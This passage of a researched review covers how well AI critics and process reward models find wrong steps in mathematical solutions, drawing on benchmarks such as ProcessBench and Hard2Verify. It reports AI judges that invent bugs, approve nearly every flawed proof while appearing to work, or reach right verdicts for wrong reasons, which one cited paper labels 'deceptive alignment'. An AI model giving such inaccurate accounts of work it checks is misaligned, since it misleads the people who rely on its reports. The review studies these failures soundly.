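Halving that takes 32 runs, each with a full written critique. Voting also removes only accidental mistakes. If the model consistently treats cos θ = cos(180° − θ) as true, every run will pass step 2, and the false step will score a perfect 1.

The third way is to ask for a grade, say from 1 to 10. This works with any model and takes one run, but no set standard separates a 7 from an 8. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, grade whole solutions to complex mathematics problems, and its agreement with human evaluation was 0.32. When it compared two versions of a single step instead, agreement was 0.88. The gap probably overstates the weakness of grades, because judging one step is easier than judging a whole solution, and random guessing between two versions would agree with a human about half the time.

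People also have trouble scoring consistently. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate critiques from 1 to 7 but mainly used the ratings to compare critiques of the same problem, since ratings were more consistent within a comparison than across problems.

Comparisons can produce a score too. With six candidates for the next step, a program can compare each with the other five and count its wins. This count only ranks the candidates against each other, so one will come top even if all six are wrong. It can guide a search, but it can't show whether a finished solution contains an error.

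### Why checking might be easier than solving

A prompted critic works the same way whether or not it wrote the solution. Saunders and colleagues raise an obvious objection to self-critique: if a model understood the flaws in its answer, it could perhaps have avoided them. They reply that recognising an error can be easier than avoiding one, and compare this with complexity theory, where checking a proposed solution can take far less work than finding it. One of their test tasks is 3-SAT, which involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. With nine variables there are 512 combinations to search, but a single unsatisfied clause is enough to reject a combination.

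The cosine problem has some of this asymmetry. Testing θ = 30° refutes the false identity, but no single value can prove a true one, so the shortcut is more useful for rejecting bad steps than for accepting good ones. The critic also has to think of testing the identity, which a model that has just used it may not do.

Saunders and colleagues reported encouraging results in 2022, though their critics were not purely prompted. They had fine-tuned OpenAI models on human-written critiques, mostly of summaries covering one aspect of a text. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, yet their critiques of their own answers were still helpful more often than those of smaller models. Labellers found planted flaws in summaries 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. Earlier OpenAI models given only a prompt wrote surprisingly good critiques, but the fine-tuned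 model's were better, and human critiques were better still.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether models can explain all the flaws they can detect. They picked the better of two answers using either the yes-or-no score or the critiques, where an answer counted as poor if its critique pointed out a flaw that a human judged real and severe. The score did better on summaries and 3-SAT, while the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models grew. The researchers suggest that models have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques, but they also mention that the score may pick up on the writing style of labellers whose summaries tend to have flaws. In either case, a score can contain information that a written critique lacks, and readers can't tell from the score whether that information is legitimate.

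*Self-Refine* (2023) turned self-critique into a loop that needs no training. A single model writes an answer, gives feedback on it, and revises the answer using the feedback, with a separate prompt for each step. The feedback and revision steps repeat until the loop meets a stopping condition. The examples include making a chat reply about table tennis more engaging and making a piece of code faster. Such outputs can nearly always be improved, but when a mathematics problem has been solved correctly, its answer should be left unchanged.

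### What became of the early gains

Several papers in 2023 reported that loops like this also improved reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated some of these experiments in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and found that the gains depended on the correct answers. The earlier experiments had checked each new answer against the answer key and stopped the loop as soon as an answer was right. Huang and colleagues ran the loop that way and then without the key, leaving the model to decide whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent after up to two rounds for the mid-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA questions require combining several facts.

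| Model and test | First answer | Answer key stops the loop | No answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

With the answer key, a right answer can never turn into a wrong one and every wrong answer gets another try, so even random guessing would raise the score. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. Suppose a program takes GPT-3.5's first answers and replaces each wrong one with a random untried option, up to twice. On average, it would fix half of the 24.2% that were wrong and reach 87.9%, not far below the 89.7% in the table.

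Without the key, the loop has to fix more than it spoils. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that the loop fixes, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. The new accuracy is

a − ab + (1 − a)f

which is higher than a only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a). For GPT-4 on GSM8K, a is 0.955 and the ratio has to exceed 21. Even if the loop fixed half of the wrong answers, it could afford to spoil only about 2.4% of the right ones. A strong solver therefore needs a critic that almost never raises a false alarm, which is why a critic's accuracy on correct solutions matters so much.

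Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of GSM8K problems, and when it did switch, it was more likely to go from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look relevant, and the researchers think asking the model to review its answer pushed it towards another option.

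The damage varied a lot between models. Llama-2-70b-chat fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K, so it must have changed at least 41% of its right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4-Turbo, from November 2023, fell from 91.5% to 90.0%, a difference of three questions in a sample of 200. The wording of the review request also mattered. After one round, Llama-2 scored 43.5% when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems and 58.0% when it asked the model to verify the answer and explain. With the second wording, GPT-4-Turbo ended one question below its starting score on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA. So the better models of 2023 could review their work without much harm, but also without any gain.

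Huang and colleagues also retested Self-Refine on CommonGen-Hard, where a model has to write text containing a given set of words. In the published results, Self-Refine raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but its feedback prompt included information about the task that the first prompt had left out. With a better first prompt, the model scored 81.8 in a single call, and the Self-Refine loop then lowered the score to 75.1 using seven calls.

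The number of extra calls matters when evaluating multi-agent debate, a related method in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Debate between three copies of GPT-3.5, with nine responses in total, scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes*, a June 2024 survey of the wider literature, reached similar conclusions. It found no earlier work in which feedback from a prompted model led to successful self-correction on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, or on some unusually suitable tasks.

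These results are about loops that rewrite answers. Scoring is easier, because in best-of-N a self-critic only ranks solutions that already exist. Flagging an error that isn't there does harm only if it puts a wrong solution ahead of a right one, so a critic that would make answers worse in a rewriting loop may still be useful for choosing among solutions.

The models have also changed. None of those that Huang and colleagues tested had been trained the way reasoning models such as o1 have been since 2024, to write long solutions and to check and revise them along the way. This training is large-scale fine-tuning, which the survey had found to help, so the 2023 figures probably understate what current models can do. A reasoning model's first answer is also different, because the model does much of its checking before giving it. QwQ did the same kind of checking on another model's work when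 it tested the false identity at 30°.

Such checking still misses errors, as shown by the false steps that Yeadon and colleagues found in physics solutions by 2026 models. Their study also suggests a limit to the survey's point about outside feedback. An answer key gives checkers outside information about the result but little about the steps, and they found no evidence that the certified answer helped checkers when only the working was wrong.

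A fair test of self-critique on current models would ask the same critic to find similar errors in its own solutions and in other models' solutions. Otherwise, a low score could mean either that the critic is weak in general or that it is especially bad at finding its own mistakes.

### A model that makes its own training data

Self-critique can also supply training data. A method called self-rewarding had a model grade its own complete responses, then trained it on the ones it preferred. This worked for following instructions but poorly for mathematics, where it could make the model worse. A 2025 version by Zhang, Liu and colleagues has the model compare individual steps instead.

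The process starts with a lot of outside help. The team trained a PRM on PRM800K, used it to pick a good and a bad version of the same step, and had o1 judge each pair and explain its choice. They kept only the pairs on which o1 agreed with the PRM and gave the same verdict when the steps were swapped. The team then used about 4,200 of these judgements, along with solutions that o1 had split into steps, to train Qwen2.5-Math models (from 2024) to solve problems step by step and to compare steps.

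From then on, the model worked alone. At each point in a solution it wrote six versions of the next step and compared them with one another. The version with the most wins became the preferred step s_b, the one with the fewest became the rejected step s_w, and the solution continued from s_b. The team then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which lowers

L = −log σ( β log [π(s_b)/π_ref(s_b)] − β log [π(s_w)/π_ref(s_w)] )

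Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed copy, and all probabilities are conditional on the problem and the earlier steps. Both terms have the same form as a step's reward in an implicit PRM. Training therefore makes the preferred step more likely than the rejected one, relative to the fixed copy.

After three rounds, the average score on six mathematics tests rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for the 72-billion-parameter model. The older method, which grades whole solutions, lowered the large model's average from 57.1% to 55.8%. But most of the large model's gain came from two small tests, AIME, where it solved three more of the 30 problems, and AMC, where it solved five more of the 40. It gained an average of 1.3 points on the other four tests. The smaller model's gains were more evenly spread.

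The model also didn't become a better judge. On 500 held-out pairs, the large model chose the right step 95.6% of the time both before and after the self-training. The small rises and falls the paper describes in between amount to one to three pairs. The big improvement came earlier, from the 4,200 outside judgements. Before those, with three examples in the prompt, the large model chose correctly 73.4% of the time and the small one 57.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The 95.6% probably overstates the large model's accuracy, because the test pairs went through the same filter, which removed cases where o1 and the PRM disagreed.

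During the self-training, the large model went from 8.4 to 5.5 steps per solution on MATH, while the average step grew from 61 to 97 units of length, so the solutions stayed about as long. The researchers describe the new steps as longer and better, and say the change is also related to what the model prefers when it judges. Longer steps may simply win more comparisons. If so, the model is learning to pack more into each step, which makes the judgements less fine-grained.

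### Are the reasons sound when the verdict is right?

A written critique is supposed to have an advantage over a bare score because people can check its reasons. That advantage shrinks if the reasons are wrong, either because the critic objects to something that isn't a fault or because it reaches the right verdict for a bad reason.

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues studied invented faults with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that critiques computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so the researchers knew which fault to look for. Contractors then ranked different critiques of the same program, and the team trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly. Both CriticGPT and prompted ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided, even though these contractors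 had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

However, both models invented bugs and complained about trivial points much more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less than prompted ChatGPT, but the researchers still call its rate quite high. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT's comments, often deleting some, made these errors less often than the model alone but more often than unaided humans.

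The two kinds of result are connected. The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include the real bug, and also a false one. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable by generating 28 partial and complete critiques of each program and keeping the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + c × number of quoted passages

A larger c favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. The researchers don't know which setting would be best for producing training data.

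They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When the critic claimed to have found a problem, a person checked it. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating, and in the rest they found no problem that serious. Without a critique, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is a little unfair because the critic had already picked out the suspicious answers in the first group.

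Two studies from early 2026 looked at cases where a model gave the right verdict for bad reasons. Both used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people say which of two responses is better and explain why, so their results are about comparing responses, not checking steps. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the main arguments in each model's critique with those in the human one. Among right verdicts, the arguments didn't match 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. Some of these critiques were false, while others made a valid but minor point and missed the main flaw.

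Failing the test doesn't prove that a critique is bad, because a model may notice a real flaw that the human didn't mention. But the researchers used it because prompted models are apparently not very good at judging critiques without a human one for comparison. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right assessment 73% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was sound, GPT-5-mini 49% and GPT-4o-mini 27%. When the models instead compared the critique's main arguments with a human critique, these figures rose to 92%, 86% and 73%.

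The same study found hardly any mismatch between answers and reasoning on MATH-500. Its explanation is that a mathematics problem has many possible answers, so bad reasoning seldom leads to the right one, whereas a choice between two responses can be right by luck half the time. This also favours asking a critic to name the first wrong step, because a ten-step solution allows eleven verdicts, including "no error", while "Is this solution correct?" allows two. The MATH-500 result needs some caution, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did the checking with the help of a reference solution, and Yeadon and colleagues found such mismatches more often in the physics solutions they examined.

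Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, examined models' reasons in more detail. They broke each human explanation into separate points, asked the model for its five main reasons, and had another model match the two lists, with each reason allowed to match only one point. Rationale consistency is the share of human points matched, averaged over the examples. The best of 19 recent models reached only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

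In one case, a user asked for advertisements for "Tips" with a limit of 100 characters. The human judge preferred response B because response A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, but noted that B left out the idea of playing in advance. Both o3 and o3-mini chose B. o3 checked the lengths and noticed the missing name, and its critique matched three of the judge's four points. o3-mini's critique matched none of them. It credited B for a heading reading "Under 100 Characters" and praised the emoji.

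The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model hiding its real aims during training. These results don't show concealment, and a model that learned shortcuts would produce the same pattern. Training a judge only on whether its verdicts were right lowered its rationale consistency. When the researchers multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons, so that a right verdict with bad reasons received little reward, consistency rose from 25% to 37%.

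Both studies therefore use human explanations as a training signal, but these are expensive to collect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to make a small number go further. Of their 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 came with human critiques. From these they trained a helper model to list the points that a good critique of a given pair of responses should cover, and to mark each point as matched, missing or misstated. With m, u and e for the three counts, the quality of a critique is

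q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three of five points, misses one and misstates one scores 6/9 = 0.67. Leaving out the misstated point would raise the score to 6/8 = 0.75, so a false claim lowers the score more than an omission does. During training, the judge gets a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 plus a multiple of q for a right one. The helper can also write lists for comparisons that have no human critique, so the method can use all 60,000 comparisons. After training, the judge works without the helper.

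The researchers measured bad reasons in the same way as Wang, Wang and colleagues, using GPT-5.5 to make the comparisons. For a judge built on Gemma3-12B, 17.1% of right verdicts came with an unreliable critique, compared with 25.8% when they removed the reward for critique quality. A critique can resemble a human one without being much use, so a more direct test is whether it helps a model improve its answers. Two other models used the critiques to revise their answers to mathematics, coding and general tasks, and improved more with critiques from the new judge than with those from judges trained in other ways.

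Even with this method, about one in six correct verdicts came with an unreliable critique. Results kept improving as the researchers added human critiques, so the method makes human critiques go further but doesn't replace them. It also requires training the critic rather than only prompting it.

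## Which finds the wrong step more often?

A small model trained as a PRM finds the first wrong step far more often than the same model does with only a prompt. A prompted critic built on a much stronger reasoning model does better than either. Both results come from ProcessBench, the December 2024 test that is the source of most of the F1 scores given so far. A harder test from October 2025 shows much the same pattern with newer critics. It is less clear how well either kind of scorer works on new subjects, or on solutions by models unlike the ones it learned from.

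### How ProcessBench works

Zheng and colleagues took problems from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH and had twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families solve them. They used 400 solutions to GSM8K problems and 1,000 for each of the other datasets, half with the right final answer and half with a wrong one. Some models put a blank line after nearly every sentence and others used very few, so the team had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct redo the paragraph breaks to make each step a complete piece of reasoning. This changed the content in under 0.5% of cases, and the team removed any solution whose final answer had changed.

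The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and first had to pass an exam. They looked for the first step with an error, which could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification. On olympiad problems they still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve the problem themselves, so the team gave them the reference solutions, which the models being tested don't get.

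Three annotators judged each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined. The team kept a solution only if three annotators gave the same verdict, which excluded about 30% of solutions from the test. The team also dropped the few solutions (under 1%) that had a wrong final answer but no error the annotators could find.

This rule makes the labels more trustworthy, but it probably also makes the test easier than real use, because the discarded solutions are likely the ones whose errors are hardest to identify. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the first three annotators all agreed only 47.8% of the time, compared with 95.9% for correct GSM8K solutions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that discarding solutions may bias the test and that some labels on the harder problems may be wrong.

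The flawed group includes solutions that reach the right answer through faulty working. These are rare on GSM8K but make up 259 of the 759 flawed solutions on Omni-MATH, about a third. A critic that solved every problem perfectly but only compared answers would pass all 259, and it wouldn't locate the wrong step in the rest.

### Training and strength both help

The table gives F1 averaged over the four datasets. The dates are those of the scorers.

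| Scorer | How it judges | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B (2023) | Trained on Monte Carlo labels | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (2024) | Trained on human labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (2024) | Prompted | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (2024) | Prompted | 61.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (2024) | Prompted | 71.5 |
| o1-mini (2024) | Prompted | 87.9 |

The second and third rows start from the same model. Zheng and colleagues made their PRM by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on PRM800K, after removing problems that also appear in ProcessBench. On the MATH part, the prompted version passed 96.8% of the correct solutions but found the error in only 14.8% of the flawed ones. After training, the model found 48.0% of the errors and still passed 90.1% of the correct solutions. Unlike the PRM, the prompted version could write out its reasoning, and its verdict was a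 majority vote over eight attempts. Training therefore probably helps more than the gap between 19.9 and 56.5 suggests.

However, a model specialised in solving mathematics problems may be a poor critic. The general Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is about the same size, scored 32.6 with the same prompt, still 24 points behind the PRM.

The result reverses when the critic can be a stronger model. o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model, checked each solution only once, and its lowest score (82.4 on Omni-MATH) was higher than the PRM's highest (68.2 on GSM8K). Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has ten times as many parameters as the PRM, scored much closer to it. The PRM was slightly ahead on MATH, the source of its training problems, by 62.6 to 61.8, but it was eight points behind on both GSM8K and Omni-MATH and four behind on OlympiadBench.

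QwQ's lead over the PRM depends heavily on the eight votes. Zheng and colleagues also ran the open critics once each with greedy decoding, in which a model always takes the most probable next token. QwQ's average was then 49.1, below the PRM's 56.5, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct lost only about three points. On OlympiadBench, QwQ passed 31.9% of the correct solutions with greedy decoding and 54.6% with voting, probably because its false alarms fall on different steps in different runs, so they split the vote while the "no error" verdicts add up. But greedy decoding may also work badly for a model that reasons at length, in which case some of the gain comes from random sampling rather than voting.

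Later PRMs scored higher than QwQ but lower than o1-mini. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from January 2025, scored 73.5, and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) reports 75.8 for its best trained model. Its ProcessBench comparison includes only two proprietary critics, GPT-4o, at 61.9, and o1-mini. So a claim that a new PRM beats proprietary models on this test may mean only that it beats GPT-4o, a general model from 2024.

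### A harder test with stronger writers

All the solutions in ProcessBench come from open models of 2024 or earlier. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *Hard2Verify* to test scorers on mathematics at the limit of what the best models could do. They took 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. Filtering left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Of these solutions, 78.5% are to open-ended problems, such as proofs, where knowing the final answer isn't enough for a critic to judge the work.

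Fifty-two people, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, spent a total of over 500 hours labelling the steps. A typical solution took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review. Under their strict rule, a step fails if it leaves out a case or applies a theorem without meeting its conditions, and every later step that depends on a failed one fails too. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 4 completely correct solutions out of 72, and the published rates imply that about 42 of the 200 solutions are completely correct.

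Pandit and colleagues tested 29 scorers. The table shows how well some of them identified the first wrong step, measured by the F1 metric used in ProcessBench.

| Scorer | Errors found (%) | Correct solutions passed (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025), prompted | 62.7 | 78.6 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025), prompted | 49.4 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| o3 (2025), prompted | 46.8 | 73.8 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), prompted | 52.5 | 52.4 | 52.5 |
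| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), prompted | 25.9 | 81.0 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (2025), trained | 28.0 | 55.6 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025), prompted | 12.0 | 92.9 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (2024), prompted | 10.1 | 42.9 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (2024), prompted | 1.3 | 97.6 | 2.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the newer test. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a prompted model of the same size and family, drops from 61.2 to 16.4, so PRM training still makes a large difference between models of similar strength. The better reasoning models score higher than both on the newer test, as o1-mini did on ProcessBench. Claude Sonnet 4's lead over the PRM is too small to mean much.

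The PRM's score is also the least certain in the table. Pandit and colleagues used 100 of the 200 solutions to choose the PRM score below which a step counts as wrong. The published rates for this PRM are consistent with a test on the other 100, of which only 18 were fully correct, so passing one more correct solution would raise its pass rate by 5.6 points.

The paper misleadingly describes such PRMs as far below random guessing. It assumes a guesser would score 50% on both flawed and correct solutions, but a solution has about nine steps, so guessing would find the first wrong one far less than half the time. A program that marked a random half of the solutions correct and picked a random step in the rest would find about 5% of the errors, for an F1 of roughly 10. The PRM scores well above that, but it is still too inaccurate to rely on.

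PRMs looked better at marking every step right or wrong than at finding the first error. UniversalPRM-7B, another trained model, scored an F1 of 60.3 at marking every step, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4 (60.4) but well below GPT-5 (85.8). It scored only 26.0 at finding the first error.

### How the weaker critics fail

Most weak critics on Hard2Verify fail by approving nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored a respectable 58.0 on ProcessBench, but on Hard2Verify it found the first error in only about 2 of the 158 flawed solutions. On ProcessBench, several small models failed the opposite way and flagged nearly every correct solution. The difference matters when filtering solutions with a critic, because a critic that approves everything lets every bad proof through while appearing to work.

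Pandit and colleagues read the verdicts of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, and found that it tended to accept claims with too little support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result but proved it for a single input. The human annotators noticed that the equality held at only one point, but Seed-OSS accepted the step without mentioning the gap in the proof. In another solution, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. Each written line could look fine, so the critic had to notice the missing case rather than check a calculation.

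The choice of prompt also changed the scores, raising some and lowering others. The researchers first asked each critic for the number of the first wrong step, as ProcessBench does. Then they asked for a verdict on every step and took the first "no". Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5 from 69.7 to 75.7, but Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. The researchers think that judging every step makes a model check more closely, which helps if the model is capable enough to benefit. They advise testing both prompts on each critic.

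Instructions that suit one test may not suit the other. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses a ProcessBench prompt with instructions for the critic to recalculate and be as critical as possible. The same prompt did not improve the results of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from 2025, on Hard2Verify. Developers can change a prompt without retraining anything, but they still need labelled examples to tell whether the change helped.

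### What about the models of 2026?

Published scores for the latest critics are scarce. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey from June, lists Hard2Verify results for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 but leaves their ProcessBench columns blank. A limited search found no ProcessBench score for a proprietary flagship model released in 2025 or 2026, and no Hard2Verify score for one released in 2026, though some may exist. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 mini as a critic on Hard2Verify, but that is a small model set to medium reasoning effort, so its results don't show what the best critics can do.

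*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, act as critics and find the first bad step taken by an agent that uses tools. It reports the share of cases in which the critic's answer matches the human one, so its results can't be compared directly with F1 scores.

A later version of *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) gives a hint of how much current critics differ. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the same solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, using the same prompt. They agreed on 88.1% of the steps, but GPT-5-mini called 19.2% of all steps wrong and Claude only 10.1%. The published rates imply that Claude accepted more than half of the steps GPT-5-mini rejected. The paper uses Claude as the reference because it is the stronger model, but without human labels, we can't know whether GPT-5-mini was raising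 false alarms or Claude was missing mistakes.

The best critics of 2026 probably do at least as well as o1-mini on ProcessBench, but that is a guess. Their scores on Hard2Verify are harder to guess, because GPT-5 missed the first error in more than a third of the flawed solutions there.

### Critics on their own solutions

Hard2Verify is close to the fair test of self-critique described earlier, because GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judge their own and the other two models' solutions to problems from the same set.

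GPT-5 and Gemini were more likely to pass a correct step if they had written it themselves. Gemini passed 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, while GPT-5's rates varied less. This could be bias towards their own work, or the models may be better at following arguments of the kind they would write. Claude passed nearly every correct step regardless of which model wrote it, but this is weak evidence of skill because it also passed more than half of the wrong steps.

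Errors are the more important half of the test, and Gemini caught a smaller share of them in its own solutions than in the others'. Pandit and colleagues connect this to earlier findings, including those of Huang and colleagues, that models struggle to correct themselves. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's errors, and all three critics did best on Claude's. Gemini's errors may just be harder to spot, in which case its low score on them doesn't show that it is especially bad at checking its own work. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't match errors for difficulty across the three sets of solutions.

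Pandit and colleagues also compared how well a model solves problems with how well it checks its solutions. For each solution, they measured the share of steps the model got right when writing it and the share on which its later verdicts matched the human labels. The second share was nearly always higher, which they see as a hopeful sign that a critic needn't be as strong as the model it checks.

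However, a critic that flags few steps can pass this comparison while missing most errors. A critic that approves every step agrees with the annotators on exactly the steps that were right, so any critic that flags more wrong steps than right ones does better. Over the whole test, approving everything would give the right verdict on 58% of steps. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right verdict on about 75%, even though it caught only 44% of the wrong steps. GPT-5 gave the right verdict on about 88% and caught 79% of the wrong steps.

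### More thinking or more votes

Giving a prompted critic more computing time can improve it without changing the model. Pandit and colleagues tried two ways of using that time to mark every step.

The first way was to let the critic think longer. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised the F1 of gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9 and that of gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6. GPT-5 improved by about 12% relative to its low-effort score. The second was to run gpt-oss-20B at low effort between 4 and 16 times and take a majority vote on each step, which made almost no difference.

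That result contrasts with QwQ's on ProcessBench, where the model seemed to gain more than 20 points from eight votes. Voting removes only accidental mistakes, such as QwQ's scattered false alarms, and a hurried critic may overlook the same gap in a proof every time. The researchers' explanation is that checking is done step by step, so spending time on each step helps more than collecting many rushed judgements. A discriminative PRM can't use longer checking or voting, since it always makes one pass and gives the same scores each time.

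### Harder problems

Hard2Verify used harder problems, solutions from stronger models, and a stricter annotation rule, so the PRM's fall from 78.3 to 37.3 can't be attributed to any one of these changes. Other experiments come closer to changing one thing at a time.

The four parts of ProcessBench give the best evidence of how difficulty affects scorers. In Zheng and colleagues' main comparison, every scorer that did reasonably well on GSM8K did worse on the harder Omni-MATH, though the size of the drop varied widely. Skywork-PRM-7B, an open PRM from 2024, fell from 70.8 to 21.0, and Math-Shepherd's PRM fell by half, from 47.9 to 23.8. The PRM trained on human labels fell from 68.2 to 44.3. It kept about 65% of its score, nearly as much as the prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (69%) but less than o1-mini (88%).

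So trained PRMs don't all break down on harder problems. The one trained on human labels held up about as well as a large prompted model, even though it had seen only MATH problems in training. Choosing the best cut-off for each dataset separately raised Skywork's Omni-MATH score by only two points, to 23.1, so a badly placed cut-off isn't the main reason for its collapse.

The problem sets differ in more than difficulty. Flawed Omni-MATH solutions average 8.6 steps and flawed GSM8K solutions 5.3, so the error could be in more places. Zheng and colleagues also left the models that write the weakest solutions out of the two olympiad sets.

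### Other subjects

*VersaPRM* tested mathematics PRMs on college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, wrote the solutions for every subject. The test uses weighted majority voting, in which each solution counts as a vote for its answer, weighted by the lowest score the PRM gave any of its steps. This measures whether a PRM helps to choose the right answer, so it gives only indirect evidence about finding errors.

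The paper reports two PRMs in detail. With 16 solutions per question, the better one, based on Qwen2.5, beat an ordinary majority vote by 4.8 points in mathematics. The gain was 2.9 points in physics and 2.0 in chemistry, where many questions involve calculation, but only 0.2 to 0.4 points in law, history and philosophy. The average gain across all subjects except mathematics was 0.7 points.

The researchers then trained a PRM on questions from all the subjects. In law, its reported gain over majority voting was 7.9%, against 1.3% for the mathematics PRM. To check whether the new PRM had merely got used to the format of the questions, they trained one version on the mathematics questions alone and another on an equally large set drawn from all the subjects. The mixed version did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it. Starting from a Llama model also worked better than starting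 from a specialised mathematics model, probably because judging a step about contract law takes some knowledge of law.

The step labels for this training came from a prompted critic, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a capable general model from 2024. Its prompt included the right answer and detailed definitions of good, acceptable and bad steps. The researchers checked 90 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 83% of those that found no error and 70% of those that did. When they removed the definitions and the right answer from the prompt, agreement on the first group fell to 7%, mostly because the model now reported errors in solutions it had previously been right to pass. The experiment removed both kinds of help together, so it doesn't show which mattered more, but it is a reason not to assume that prompted critics will work in new subjects without extra help.

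Questions about tables allow a more direct comparison, with labels on individual steps. In *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data*, Tang, Zhou and Mesgar (2025) trained several generative PRMs on two datasets of Wikipedia tables, WTQ and TabFact. They tested the PRMs on both datasets and on two others not used in training, CRT, which has more complicated questions about Wikipedia tables, and SciTab, which has claims about tables in scientific papers. Some of the PRMs could also write and run a short Python program to check a step. The prompted critic was QwQ-32B, the 2025 successor to the preview model in ProcessBench. The researchers labelled 1,916 steps by hand, and the table gives the percentage that each model judged correctly.

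| Scorer | WTQ | TabFact | CRT | SciTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, prompted, no code | 90.3 | 88.6 | 81.6 | 84.8 |
| Trained 7B model, no code | 81.1 | 80.4 | 71.6 | 74.7 |
| Trained 7B model, runs code | 91.4 | 90.1 | 77.6 | 84.9 |
| Trained 32B model, runs code | 93.7 | 94.7 | 83.2 | 85.7 |
| The same 32B model without its code | 84.8 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 80.9 |

These are plain accuracies, and 71% of the steps were correct, so a scorer that approved every step would get about 71% overall. The small PRM without code may do hardly better than that on CRT.

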